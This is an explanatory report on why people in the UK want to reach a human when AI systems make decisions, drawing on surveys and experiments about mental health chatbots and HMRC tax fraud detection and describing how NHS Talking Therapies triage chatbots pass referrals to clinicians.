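# Reaching a human when an AI decision causes distress: mental health chatbots and tax fraud detection

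## What it means to ask for a human, and the study that found the demand

Health services, tax authorities and private companies use software to answer, sort and judge people, often without staff looking at the individual case. When the software makes a mistake, the person affected may want to speak to a human. How much they want this depends on what is at stake, and the wish is strongest in two British examples, a mental health chatbot and the detection of tax fraud.

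In the health example, a distressed person opens a health service's website and types a few lines into a chat window. A chatbot, a program that holds text conversations, replies within seconds. It tracks the person's mood, offers advice and support, and can put them in touch with a mental health professional. The person may not realise at first that no human is reading. If the replies don't address the problem, it matters whether and how quickly the person can reach a nurse or therapist through the chat.

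The tax example begins with a message from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority. Software has checked the taxpayer's records and other information and flagged the taxpayer for a person to review. The flag is not yet a finding of fraud, and an investigator may already be looking at the case, but the taxpayer can't see any of this. They know only that HMRC suspects them. They may have an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, and they want to give it to someone who can act on it.

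### Three places for a person

People who ask for "a human" may want one involved at different stages. An official may have to approve a decision before it takes effect. A member of staff may be reachable while the process is still running, as when a nurse takes over a chat. Or someone may re-examine a decision after it is made, with the power to change it, which is human review in the proper sense. An escalation is the transfer of a case from the system to a person, and the handover is the moment in a live conversation when that person takes over.

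"Human in the loop" can broadly mean any arrangement in which a person takes part in an automated process. In that sense it covers all of these, so it is a poor guide to what a service offers. Scholars have tried to define it more narrowly. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They call this definition problematic, but chose it because regulators tend to think that way. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, would keep the term for someone whose contribution the decision cannot do without. They compare this person to a gate, and they compare someone who can step into a process that would otherwise run by itself to a switch. They describe the second person as "on" the loop.

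If an official must approve each fraud case before a letter goes out, no letters go out when the official is off sick. If the official instead has an hour to veto each letter before the software sends it, every letter goes out unread during that absence. The organisation could describe both arrangements as having a human in the loop, so the difference is easy to miss from outside.

A system may also involve a human at one stage but not at others. An investigator may review every flag while the taxpayer has no way to reach that investigator. A chatbot may have a button that calls a nurse, although nobody approves the messages the user sees before pressing it. A service may grant a thorough review weeks later but leave the person with nobody to talk to until then.

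Official guidance leaves room for such gaps. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) tells departments that humans should validate high-risk decisions. For chatbots, where it considers that real-time human review may be impossible, it asks for human control through testing before launch and regular checks afterwards, and for a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review. These measures are sensible, but a department could adopt them all and still run a chatbot with no handover to a person. A department can offer that handover even if nobody can check every reply as it appears. In its online help service, HMRC lets users on some lines of business move from the chatbot to a webchat with an adviser.

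Baum and Laux distinguish intervening in a particular decision from periodic inspection, such as a weekly audit, which leads to changes in how the system behaves in future. An audit may spare future taxpayers a false accusation, but it doesn't help someone who has already been falsely accused unless somebody also reopens that case.

It also matters whether the affected person can tell that a human is involved. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish between whether a human is in the loop and whether one appears to be. In "faux automation", a process looks fully automatic but people make decisions behind the scenes. In "skeuomorphic humanity" (designers call a new object skeuomorphic when it keeps the look of an old one), a machine has full control but users believe they are dealing with a person. *Strange Loops* argues that either mismatch can deprive people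 of a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions. The two British examples fit this argument well. A taxpayer who does not know that an investigator has the file cannot address an explanation to that investigator, and a chatbot user who mistakes the program for a nurse has no reason to ask for one.

A visible human does not guarantee meaningful oversight either. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgement, provides none. Involvement is meaningful when the person has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result.

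### How the researchers put the question

The main evidence on where the British public wants such a person comes from research that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, commissioned from the research firm BritainThinks. The results appeared in CDEI's *AI Governance* (2022), dated April 2022, and CDEI released them publicly on 29 March 2023 (CDEI, 2023). On the same day, ministers presented a policy paper that the research had helped inform, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (UK Government, 2023). They used it to ask readers whether existing routes to contest AI-related harms or obtain redress for them were adequate.

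BritainThinks recruited 41 members of the public: 19 from England, eight from Scotland and seven each from Wales and Northern Ireland. They varied in age, ethnicity, education, digital literacy and health, and included people with mild or moderate mental health conditions. Because most people know little about AI, the researchers spread the work over three weeks in March and early April 2022. Participants first met in seven online focus groups, where they gave their unprompted views. In the second week, each completed online activities alone on five uses of AI. They then met in seven more focus groups to explain the reasons for their answers.

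The five uses were video screening of job applicants at a supermarket, a mental health chatbot, tax fraud detection at HMRC, shopping suggestions and news recommendations. For each, participants considered what information people should receive, which personal data the system could fairly use, and what someone should be able to do about a decision they disagreed with.

Alongside the discussion groups, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 4,120 UK adults between 14 and 18 March. The poll covered the groups' topics of recruitment, the chatbot and tax fraud, and added music streaming, the organ transplant list and police facial recognition. Poll respondents gave quick answers on a subject that the 41 group participants had a fortnight to think over.

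### The wish for a human rises with the stakes

By the end, most participants agreed that AI's benefits to society outweighed its risks, and they saw it as a possible cure for human bias. They trusted it less where a wrong decision could seriously harm someone, where no back-up existed, or where a good decision required understanding a person's emotions or circumstances. The more a wrong decision would affect someone personally, the more participants wanted to speak to a human who could put it right.

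Participants rated the risk from shopping suggestions as low compared with the other cases, though they could imagine the software going wrong, even hurtfully, as when a supermarket's website shows baby products to someone who is struggling to conceive. They wanted a button that would stop a product from appearing again and would keep working. They responded similarly to news recommendations, but worried that people with anxiety might repeatedly see distressing coverage, such as reports on the war in Ukraine. Even a trivial use may matter a good deal to a particular user, but participants wanted to fix this with a control in the settings.

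Recruitment lay in between. Participants trusted a rejection by software less than one by a manager, and a job matters financially. But they were content to contact the company afterwards, as long as it sent a detailed, personal explanation rather than a generic reply.

With the chatbot, expectations rose sharply. Participants wanted the service to make clear at the start that the user was talking to a bot, and that people in crisis should seek urgent help elsewhere. They overwhelmingly wanted the ability to reach a human, immediately if necessary, and one of them specified that this should hold at any point in the conversation. They also thought that the software should recognise when it could not give adequate support and should then transfer the user automatically. These are separate safeguards. A button depends on the user knowing that they need more help and having the energy to ask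 for it, while automatic transfer depends on the software noticing, and many of the same participants had very little faith in its ability to recognise emotion. Asking for both makes sense, since either may fail. (How a real service decides whom to pass to a clinician is a matter for a later section.)

In the tax case, participants wanted a report stating which specific piece of information led to the flag, what kinds of data the software used, and how HMRC had obtained them. Nearly all thought it fair to use tax records, but a majority, 25 against 15, thought it unfair to use social media posts. One participant said that clues from social media were a particular reason for wanting to talk to someone, because such clues may mislead.

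The scenario already included a human, because the software passed its flags to investigators. Participants assumed that the investigator would correct wrong flags, but they had little trust that either the AI or the investigator would spot an error. They therefore expected to be able to discuss the suspicion with someone at HMRC once it had contacted them. One participant observed that a person may have a reasonable excuse for suddenly coming into money, and that a human could understand why such an anomaly had occurred. Only the taxpayer can supply that excuse, so the group was not satisfied with an investigator reviewing the same data.

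### Two different reasons

CDEI attributes the strong demand in the chatbot case to people feeling that AI lacked understanding or empathy, and in the tax fraud case to the significant distress a wrong decision would cause the person.

These reasons call for different things from the human. Someone who confides in a chatbot may feel that nobody has understood them even when its advice is correct, and more accurate advice would not change that. A taxpayer suspected of fraud wants to be cleared, so a sympathetic adviser without the power to clear them would be of limited use. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may play. The tax case mainly calls for a corrective role, which includes putting errors right, while the chatbot case mainly calls for a dignitary role, which concerns the respect owed to the person affected.

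The wish to be understood and the wish to have errors corrected overlap. Participants also feared that a chatbot might give a vulnerable person incorrect information, with serious consequences for their health, which is a worry about error. In the tax case, an investigator who sees why someone's spending has jumped is understanding the person as well as correcting a mistake. Most people who ask for a human probably want both, in proportions that depend on the service.

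### What the poll adds

Poll respondents answered a narrower question about who should make the decision. They could say that only humans should make it, or that technology could play a part as long as a human made the final decision. Their answers by ethnicity were as follows.

| Use and answer | Black respondents (129) | Asian respondents (183) | White respondents (3,568) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment: only humans should decide | 15% | 14% | 41% |
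| Recruitment: technology may help, a human decides | 72% | 77% | 48% |
| Tax fraud: only humans should decide | 25% | 24% | 29% |
| Tax fraud: technology may help, a human decides | 68% | 45% | 57% |
| Mental health chatbot: only humans should decide | 71% | 19% | 46% |
| Mental health chatbot: technology may help, a human decides | 22% | 74% | 43% |

White respondents made up most of the sample, so their figures are the most reliable. If the two answers were alternatives, as their wording suggests, between 86% and 89% of white respondents wanted a human to make the final decision in each of these uses. The share who wanted no technology involved varied more. It was lowest for tax fraud detection, at 29%, compared with 46% for the chatbot. On that reading, many respondents accepted software that searches tax records but still wanted a person to make the final decision.

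The figures for Black and Asian respondents deserve much less weight. BritainThinks warned that these samples were small and that differences in age or region might explain the results, and it called for further research. Some of the figures are also odd. Among Black respondents, 76% expected the mental health chatbot to have a positive impact on society, yet 71% said that only humans should make the decision. The question may be part of the problem. A tax investigation leads to a recognisable decision, but a supportive conversation consists of many small replies, so respondents may have interpreted "the decision" in a chat differently.

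The poll question is also about a human approving a decision before it takes effect, while the focus groups mostly talked about reaching someone during a conversation or after an accusation. Support for a human making the final decision is therefore not direct evidence that people want to talk to that human. BritainThinks reported that poll respondents, too, had stronger expectations of a human when challenging a decision in the high-risk uses than in the low-risk one.

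### How far the findings carry

All of the scenarios were imaginary. The recruitment criteria called for some people who had recently changed jobs, received benefits or tracked their health with an app, but not for anyone who had been through a tax investigation. People are not always good at predicting what they would want under that kind of strain. Some evidence from real customers supports the study's finding in the tax case. NatCen's *Understanding HMRC customer appetite for dealing with their taxes online*, based on a survey of 3,644 people in November 2022, describes confident and digitally capable customers who chose offline channels because they needed reassurance and feared punishment for mistakes. These customers had ordinary tax business, so the survey supports reassurance and fear of punishment as motives but does not show how people under suspicion behave.

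A harder problem is that participants knew the harmless uses, shopping and news recommendations, from daily life, while the threatening ones, the chatbot and the fraud software, were unfamiliar. BritainThinks observed that participants had less trust in less familiar uses and stricter expectations of them. With five uses and 41 people, nobody can tell how much of the wish for a human came from the possible harm and how much from unfamiliarity.

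That matters because the fieldwork took place in March 2022, about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants tended to associate AI with targeted advertising and robots, and few had probably had a long, fluent conversation with a machine. NatCen later found that 61% of adults had heard of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and that 40% had used them. If much of the demand came from unfamiliarity with AI, the demand should have weakened since, at least for chatbots. Familiarity seems less likely to reduce the fear of being falsely accused of fraud. The next section covers the later surveys.

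The BritainThinks researchers questioned whether the demand was practical. Participants had said that people could hold an AI system to account by changing the data it used about them or by being referred to a human to challenge a decision. The researchers cautioned that both might become more burdensome for providers and users as AI spread, but participants struggled to think of alternatives.

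## Why people want a human: what surveys and experiments show

The 2022 study left it unclear whether people want a human because of what a machine might do to them or because the machine is strange to them. Larger surveys and a few experiments since then suggest that "I want to speak to a human" can express at least five wishes: to be understood and cared about, to be heard, to have unusual circumstances taken into account, to get an error corrected, and to have someone answerable for the result. A better machine could satisfy some of these wishes, but others seem to need a person however good the machine becomes.

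### The later surveys and who paid for them

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, ran the most careful survey, *How do people feel about AI?*, with the Alan Turing Institute. In October and November 2024, 3,513 UK residents took part, drawn from a panel that NatCen had recruited at random. Of those invited, 62% responded. Responsible AI UK and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded the work with public money.

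Mental health chatbots were among the least popular of the eight uses of AI in the survey, with 63% of respondents concerned about them and 36% seeing them as beneficial. For general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, 47% were concerned and 63% saw a benefit. The same kind of model may run both, so the difference probably lies in the use, although many respondents may not have known that the two can share a model. The use closest to tax fraud detection was software that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, which concerned 59%.

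In the institute's previous survey, two years earlier, only 44% were concerned about the welfare software. The samples differ somewhat, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but the worry shows no sign of fading. Unfamiliarity may still explain some of it, because only 18% of respondents had heard of the welfare software, and people who had heard of a given use mostly viewed it more favourably.

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) compares people who had seen a health professional use a chatbot in a consultation with people who hadn't. Of those who had never seen it, as far as they knew, 24% said they would be comfortable with it. Of the 171 who had, 54% were comfortable. Perhaps the experience reassured them, or perhaps doctors used the chatbot with patients who didn't mind. Either way, some of the resistance recorded in surveys comes from people who are only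 imagining what it would be like.

The polling company Focaldata carried out the King's survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026, and King's names no outside funder. The charity Mental Health UK paid Censuswide to poll 2,000 people aged 16 and over in autumn 2025, and published the results as *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*.

The evidence on contact with government comes from a survey of 2,000 adults by the Contact Centre Management Association (CCMA), whose members run call centres. The survey appeared in the CCMA's *Beyond Demographics* (2026), which was supported by Route 101, a technology company that also supplies HMRC. *People still want a human touch amid public sector's AI push* (Horton, 2026) reports that 65% wanted more human interaction in healthcare, 52% from central government and 39% from local councils. The CCMA has an obvious interest in finding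 that people want to talk to someone, but that doesn't readily explain why healthcare and central government came first and second, and the ranking agrees with the other surveys.

### To be understood and cared about

In an Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 68% of respondents chose the loss of contact between people from a list of possible worries about mental health chatbots. Fewer chose misleading advice (62%) or inaccurate suggestions about treatment (49%). For robots that help with physical care, such as lifting patients out of bed, 82% worried that patients would miss out on human company. Lack of human emotional connection was also the most common concern in Mental Health UK's poll, at 40%, ahead of inaccurate or harmful advice at 29%.

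These answers concern something other than competence, but surveys rarely separate the two clearly. In a customer service survey by Metrigy (2026), a commercial analyst firm, 85% of consumers preferred human agents to AI ones, and 77% still did if they were assured the AI would resolve the problem. Some respondents may not have believed the assurance, and customer service is very different from therapy. But if people preferred humans only to get the problem solved, the figure should have fallen from 85% by much more than eight points.

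The King's researchers also asked half of their sample whether they would trust an AI system or a doctor more to get the right outcome. For psychological therapy, 78% chose the doctor and 5% the AI, a wider gap than for detecting skin cancer, predicting strokes or setting priorities in an emergency department. The other half had to imagine a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". In that group, about 55% trusted the doctor more to provide therapy and about 12% trusted the AI more.

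A few words of description produced a large drop, of about 23 points. People who ask for a human therapist evidently want someone with attention to spare, and they place less value on a human who has none. A service that passes distressed users to an exhausted member of staff would give them a human without the attention they wanted. The question was about outcomes, though, so the drop may also reflect a fear that tired doctors make mistakes.

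A better machine might meet this wish, because understanding, in the sense of grasping what someone has said and answering it aptly, is a skill that software can improve at. A third of the Ada Lovelace respondents thought a mental health chatbot might feel like a human and help to prevent isolation, and 27% of the chatbot users in Mental Health UK's poll said they had felt less alone.

The wish to be cared about is harder to meet, because it depends on who or what is replying as well as on the words. A user who believes that machines cannot care will not feel cared about by one, and better replies won't help much. Designers could let the user think that a person is writing, but 63% of the Ada Lovelace respondents named that confusion as a worry. If someone believes that machines cannot care, only a person can meet this wish. Many people seem not to believe this, or not to mind.

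### To be heard

People judge an authority partly by how fairly it reaches a decision, whether or not the decision suits them. Psychologists call this kind of fairness procedural justice. It usually includes a chance to give one's side, neutrality, respect and an explanation. The chance to speak was central to early versions of the theory, because people who had contributed to a decision tended to find both the process and the result fairer.

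Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025), in *‘To whom am I speaking?’*, tested whether it matters if a human or a machine responds when someone reports a crime to the police. In September 2023 they recruited 640 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read about a woman called Jane who comes home to find either graffiti on her property or signs of a burglary, and reports it in an online chat. Some read that she was chatting with a human operator, Robin, and the others that she was chatting with a machine, Bobbybot. The wording was otherwise the same for Robin and Bobbybot. At the end, the operator either promised to send an officer as soon as possible or only recorded the information.

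Participants rated the fairness of the process on nine items, including whether the police had listened to Jane before making decisions and had treated her with respect. They rated the process 0.32 standard deviations fairer with the human operator than with the chatbot. If ratings in both groups followed a bell curve, the average reader of the human version would have given a higher rating than about 63% of those who read the chatbot version. Readers also found the human's explanation clearer, even though the chatbot gave the same one. They were more inclined to believe that the human had based decisions on facts, although the researchers had expected the chatbot to do better on this measure.

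The effect is modest. The type of crime mattered slightly more, with the police seeming fairer in the graffiti case by 0.42 standard deviations. Operator and crime together accounted for only 7% of the variation in the ratings. The paper is also inconsistent. According to the abstract, judgements of interpersonal treatment and neutrality did not differ significantly between the two operators, but the results tables show significant differences in favour of the human on process fairness and on deciding by the facts.

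There is a further difficulty with the comparison. Of the 320 people who read the human version, 65 later said that Jane had been talking to a machine, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Nobody made the opposite mistake. If those 65 were the readers who found the chat most mechanical, removing them made the human operator look better than he or she deserved. (It is also telling that a fifth of readers took a human, introduced as one, for a machine.)

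The experiment gives only weak support to the idea, suggested by the 2022 study, that higher stakes strengthen the preference for a human. The estimated preference was larger for burglary, at 0.39 standard deviations, than for graffiti, at 0.25, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The two crimes may be too similar in stakes to test the idea well, since neither was in progress and neither put Jane herself under suspicion.

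The same team ran a second experiment with 648 people, described in the briefing *What do the public expect from online crime reporting?* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2024). This time the crime was always a burglary, and the researchers varied how politely and respectfully the operator treated Jane. Politeness and respect significantly affected how satisfied people were with the handling of the case when the operator was human, but had little or no effect when it was a chatbot. Participants could still tell a fair chatbot from an unfair one. The briefing gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much confidence to place in this result.

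Bradford and colleagues favour an explanation based on what respectful treatment communicates. When an officer treats someone with respect, that person learns that a representative of the community regards them as a member in good standing. The message counts only if the sender can hold a view of someone, and many people doubt that a machine can. In support, the researchers cite experiments by Bellaiche and colleagues in which people preferred the same works of art when they believed a human had made them.

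A simpler explanation would also fit. An officer has to make an effort to be courteous at the end of a long day, while a chatbot's courtesy reflects only how someone programmed it. Under either explanation, adding sympathetic phrases to a tax authority's chatbot is unlikely to achieve much.

A machine can still do much of the work of listening. It can take down a full account at any hour, ask about what is missing and explain what will happen next. In the first experiment, people who thought the process was fair also tended to think the result was fair, and this link was about as strong for the chatbot as for the human. But a machine alone can't provide a listener with the power to act. Someone who types an explanation for a sudden rise in income into a form that no official reads hasn't been heard, and the same would be true if an official had typed it for them.

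### To have unusual circumstances taken into account

When the Ada Lovelace respondents considered welfare software, 60% worried that it would be less able than welfare officers to take account of individual circumstances, while only 35% worried that it would be less accurate. For software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, the figures were 59% and 25%.

A person with an unusual life can accept that a system is right about nearly everyone and still fear that it will be wrong about them, because accuracy is measured over many cases. Researchers studying medical AI call this worry uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine will treat the patient as an average case. Higher average accuracy doesn't address it. To reassure such a person, an organisation would have to show that the system performs well on cases like theirs, or that someone can step in when it doesn't.

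The kind of task also seems to matter. Bradford and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee in which people thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at drawing up work schedules, but less fair at hiring. Deciding whether a taxpayer has a reasonable explanation is more like hiring than scheduling, and supporting someone in distress is even more so. Horton reports that in the CCMA survey, 48% preferred email for simple matters such as changing account details, while 55% preferred the telephone for complex matters and 68% for urgent ones. Software now answers telephones too, so preferring the telephone isn't quite the same as preferring a person, but most respondents probably pictured a person answering.

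In principle, a program could satisfy this wish without a human. It would need information about the inheritance and permission to treat it as an explanation. Older systems often had neither, because they worked from fixed fields and had nowhere to record an inheritance. A language model can read free text, which removes at least that obstacle.

Problems arise in circumstances that nobody foresaw, where the right answer may be to depart from the rule. An official can do that and defend the decision to a superior. An organisation might let software do the same, but at considerable risk to the public's money or someone's health, and for now most organisations would want a person to make the exception. Human officials can be rigid too. The same respondents worried just as often (60%) that welfare officers would rely too heavily on the software instead of their own judgement, in which case reaching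 an officer would not help the claimant.

### To get an error corrected

People's wish to have mistakes put right shows most clearly in what they say about complaints. CCMA's *Voice of the Contact Centre Consumer* (2026) reports a separate survey of 2,000 adults, carried out in February 2026 with support from the video-call company Zoom. Willingness to use self-service had grown since 2024 for most kinds of query, including by 14 percentage points for routine servicing and technical support, but had fallen by four points for complaints. People seem to be getting used to dealing with machines but no more willing to rely on one after something has gone wrong.

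In the Ada Lovelace survey, 65% of respondents said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI. Only laws and regulations had more support, at 72%. These answers don't show that respondents wanted a person to handle the appeal. They ticked items on a list, and a right of appeal is easy to approve of.

The King's researchers asked what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with the patient's own doctor about a diagnosis. A majority, 55%, wanted a second doctor to review the case before anyone made a decision, 26% would leave it to their own doctor, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed it to be more accurate in such cases. Since one doctor is already involved, the majority seem to want an independent check, and to think of another doctor as the natural source of one.

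The researchers asked people when they would accept AI decisions about their care without a professional reviewing them, and 36% said a professional would always have to review them. Others would accept such decisions for minor conditions (27%), or once AI had proved as accurate as professionals (23%) or more accurate (23%). People could choose several answers, so these groups overlap, but proof of better accuracy would still persuade only a minority. Among people aged 65 and over, 47% insisted on review, compared with 21% of those under 25.

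Participants in the police experiment judged the result as well as the conversation. After the burglary, they thought the result fairer when a chatbot sent an officer (0.03 on a scale where the average is zero) than when a human only recorded the crime (−0.37). Sending an officer made more than twice as much difference as having a human operator. After the graffiti, they thought the result about as fair when a human only recorded the crime as when a chatbot sent someone. So where the harm was greater, participants cared more about whether the police acted than about whether a human handled the report.

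That is some reason to think that a machine could meet this wish if it corrected errors. It would have to accept new information, check it independently and have the authority to reverse the decision. People have good grounds for doubting that the software they are using can do all this, and until it can, asking for a human is a sensible way to look for someone who can. Much of the demand for a human may therefore come from wanting errors corrected, and it could weaken if machines corrected them.

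### To have someone answerable

In the Ada Lovelace survey, 52% of respondents also worried that it would be difficult to know who was responsible for a mistake by welfare software, and 46% had the same worry about mental health chatbots. Even if an authority cancels a false accusation within an hour, the accused person may still want someone to admit that it was wrong and explain how it happened.

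King's asked whom people would hold most responsible if a doctor used AI to read a scan and missed a health problem. More than half chose either the doctor or other professional (34%) or the NHS trust or hospital that had introduced the system (24%). Another 20% would share out the responsibility, 10% chose the regulators and 6% chose the company that had developed the AI.

Better software would not meet this wish, because answering for a decision means owing the affected person an account of it and bearing some consequence if the account is poor, and software can't bear consequences. But the answerable party doesn't have to be the person who takes the call. An organisation can accept responsibility, name a senior official and pay compensation without letting anyone speak to an adviser. It can also offer calls with a junior adviser who is pleasant but has no responsibility for the decision.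 Of the five wishes, this one most clearly needs a human somewhere, though it is perhaps also the easiest to satisfy without a conversation.

### People who would rather talk to a machine

In these surveys, however, most people who had used AI for mental health support thought it had helped. In Mental Health UK's poll, 37% said they had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, and 66% of those users had found it beneficial. About a quarter (24%) said it had helped them manage difficult feelings. In the King's survey, 68% of those who had used AI for therapy or wellbeing support thought it had been good for their mental health. The public as a whole was more negative about such use, with 42% calling it bad for people's mental health and 31% calling it good.

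Some users chose a chatbot because no other person was involved. In the King's survey, a quarter of those who had used AI for health purposes said one of their main reasons was to discuss their concerns anonymously. Fourteen percent said they felt uncomfortable talking about these things with friends or family, and 10% said the same of professionals. In Mental Health UK's poll, 24% of users mentioned discomfort with friends or family. The poll also found that 42% of men and 33% of women had used a chatbot for this purpose, and the charity notes that men have traditionally been slower to seek help.

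For someone who is ashamed, a machine is a safe place to talk because there is nobody behind it to think less of them, though that also makes it a poor source of care. A service that insisted on a human from the first message would probably lose some of these people. They might still want a person later, once they had worked out what to say, and they would then need a handover they could control.

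Some people also expect a machine to treat them more fairly. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 44% thought loan software would be less likely to discriminate than bank staff, 39% thought so of welfare software compared with welfare officers, and 27% of mental health chatbots compared with professionals. Bradford and colleagues mention research at airport security checkpoints where technology made the process seem fairer and more trustworthy. Other experiments on policing suggest the opposite. Bradford and colleagues cite earlier work by Hobson and colleagues as evidence that people can see an algorithm's decision as less fair than an officer's. *Artificial fairness?* (Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing the same decision from each. People who have met prejudice from officials have a particular reason to prefer a machine, and population averages would hide this.

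High satisfaction among users probably overstates how much chatbots help. People who disliked a chatbot may have stopped early and remember it vaguely, while those it suited carried on. Users also can't easily tell whether they would have recovered without it. In Mental Health UK's poll, 11% of users said a chatbot had made them more anxious or depressed. In the King's survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health advice said they had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of something the chatbot said, though some of them no doubt had nothing seriously wrong and didn't need an appointment. Still, the benefit is real to the users who report it, and there are too many of them to treat the preference for a human as universal.

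### What people say and what they choose

Most people (78%) trust a doctor more than an AI to provide therapy, but 10% of the population say they have used a chatbot for therapy or wellbeing support instead of seeing a trained professional. The question about trust doesn't account for whether a doctor is available. In practice, people may be choosing between a chatbot tonight and a therapist in several months. In the King's survey, a quarter of those who used AI for health gave long waits for NHS services as a main reason, and 46% gave convenience.

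Surveys tend to overstate how often people would choose a human, because a respondent who ticks "more human interaction" does not have to wait in a telephone queue. Behaviour understates the preference when no human is available. Someone who uses a chatbot because they cannot get a therapist has shown only that they prefer it to nothing, so an organisation that counts them as satisfied with automation is misreading their choice.

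Even the number of people who use mental health chatbots is uncertain. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 7% of the public had used one, while Mental Health UK reported 37% a year later. Use has probably grown, but the surveys also asked different questions. The institute described a specialised tool, usually from a private company, that responds to emotions and offers support. The charity counted any AI chatbot, and most of the users in its survey had turned to general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

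Experiments like the police study avoid some of these problems because participants never have to say whether they like machines. But the participants were only reading about Jane. They had not been burgled that day, were not waiting for an officer, and were not offered a choice between Robin and Bobbybot. A better test, which none of the surveys and experiments described here ran, would offer people in real difficulty both options at once, with an honest estimate of the wait for each, and record which they chose and whether they later switched.

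In the King's figures, 36% of chatbot users had consulted AI for general health advice in addition to a GP or other NHS service, and 21% had done so instead of one. For therapy and wellbeing support, both figures were 14%. This suggests that people with physical complaints more often also have a professional involved, who might catch what the chatbot misses. A larger share of mental health use happens without a professional, and in those cases any route to a human would have to start from the chatbot.

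## How a mental health triage chatbot passes someone to a clinician

In England, people can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the health service's treatment programme for anxiety and depression, which received 1.83 million referrals in 2023/24. On many local services' websites, a triage chatbot takes the details. It records the person's symptoms and risks and helps decide which service should see them and how soon. About 40% of the local services use Limbic Access, from the company Limbic. Another company, Wysa, works with 28 services and offers a similar tool called the Digital Referral Assistant. Unlike general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, both tools are designed to produce a record for a clinician, who still has to assess the person before treatment starts.

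The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, examined both tools. NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) describe how the tools work, but the descriptions come largely from the companies, so they are a better guide to the design than to what happens when something goes wrong.

### One referral, from the first message to the report

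Suppose someone who has felt low for months opens the local service's website at eleven at night. Wysa says that over a third of its users complete the referral between 6pm and 9am.

Limbic Access checks the person's age and GP, because a service normally takes only people of certain ages whose GP is in its area. It also collects contact details and demographic information. People answer by typing, pressing buttons or ticking boxes. The clinical questions include three standard questionnaires: the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about depression; the GAD-7, which has seven about anxiety; and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which measures how far mental health problems interfere with daily life. Other questions cover alcohol, drugs, medication and employment. People can send the referral without answering the clinical questions, but about 97% answer them.

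Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, point out that services don't typically collect these questionnaires at referral. This is probably the best safety argument for the chatbot. Someone who fills in a bare web form may not mention suicide until a clinician asks at the assessment, perhaps weeks later, whereas the chatbot can ask the same night.

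Limbic Access checks for danger in three ways. The last PHQ-9 question asks how often the person has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. The chatbot also records whether the person says they can keep themselves safe, and it searches what they type for words and phrases that suggest risk.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chatbot Limbic Access responds when someone indicates a high level of acute risk, such as suicidal intent. The chatbot immediately directs them to the emergency services and sends a "crisis alert" to the local service. These steps escalate the case but don't hand the chat over to a clinician.

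A machine learning model estimates which problem the person most likely has, from a list that includes depression, panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. If the answer is uncertain, the model selects further questionnaires on particular anxiety disorders. Limbic says the model is about 93% accurate at identifying the problem, but that figure doesn't measure how well the tool detects danger.

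Wysa's tool first collects the details needed for a referral, then asks the clinical questions once the service has accepted the referral. It searches free text for signs of self-harm and domestic violence. Each service can change the questions, their order and the flags that staff receive.

| Step | What does it |
|---|---|
| Checking age and GP area | Fixed rules |
| Scoring the questionnaires | Fixed arithmetic |
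| Searching free text for danger | A search for risk phrases, to which Wysa adds natural language processing (techniques for analysing ordinary text, which may include machine learning) |
| Estimating the likely problem and choosing extra questionnaires | Machine learning, in Limbic Access |
| Flagging people for priority | In Wysa's tool, criteria that the service sets |
| Deciding what is wrong and which treatment to offer | A clinician |

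### Who reads the report, and when

The Limbic report appears in the service's patient record system. It gives the risk level near the top, with the score on the last PHQ-9 question, any risk phrases the software found and the person's answer about keeping safe. Short tags such as "high risk" or "veteran" help staff set priorities. The report also lists the likely problems, the questionnaire scores and what the person named as their main concern. Staff took just under two minutes on average to review this information.

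Who opens the referral first depends on the service. In a review commissioned by NICE, University of Liverpool researchers consulted eight experts and described three arrangements. In one, a health professional checks every referral for risk. In another, an administrator looks first and passes any warning signs to a professional. In the third, staff invite the person to book an assessment, and nobody judges the risk until that appointment. Wysa says a clinician reviews every case that comes through its tool.

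When professionals are concerned about a referral, they contact the person to make sure they are safe, ask for more information and direct them to the right service. Staff may tell people who seem to be at high risk to contact NHS crisis services.

A reviewer for NHS England, which runs the health service, commented that clinicians assess risk one to one with patients, and that it wouldn't usually be possible at this earlier stage. The Liverpool researchers left their account unchanged. If NHS England is right, a "low risk" tag helps staff sort referrals but doesn't mean anyone has assessed the person.

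The assessment usually takes place by telephone and lasts 45 to 60 minutes. The clinician checks the referral information, discusses the person's problems and aims, and draws up a treatment and safety plan. If more than two weeks have passed since the person completed the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, the clinician should repeat them, because the answers may be out of date. NICE heard that some areas used digital tools to bypass the assessment and start people on digital therapy. This goes against the programme's manual, which requires a trained clinician to assess everyone.

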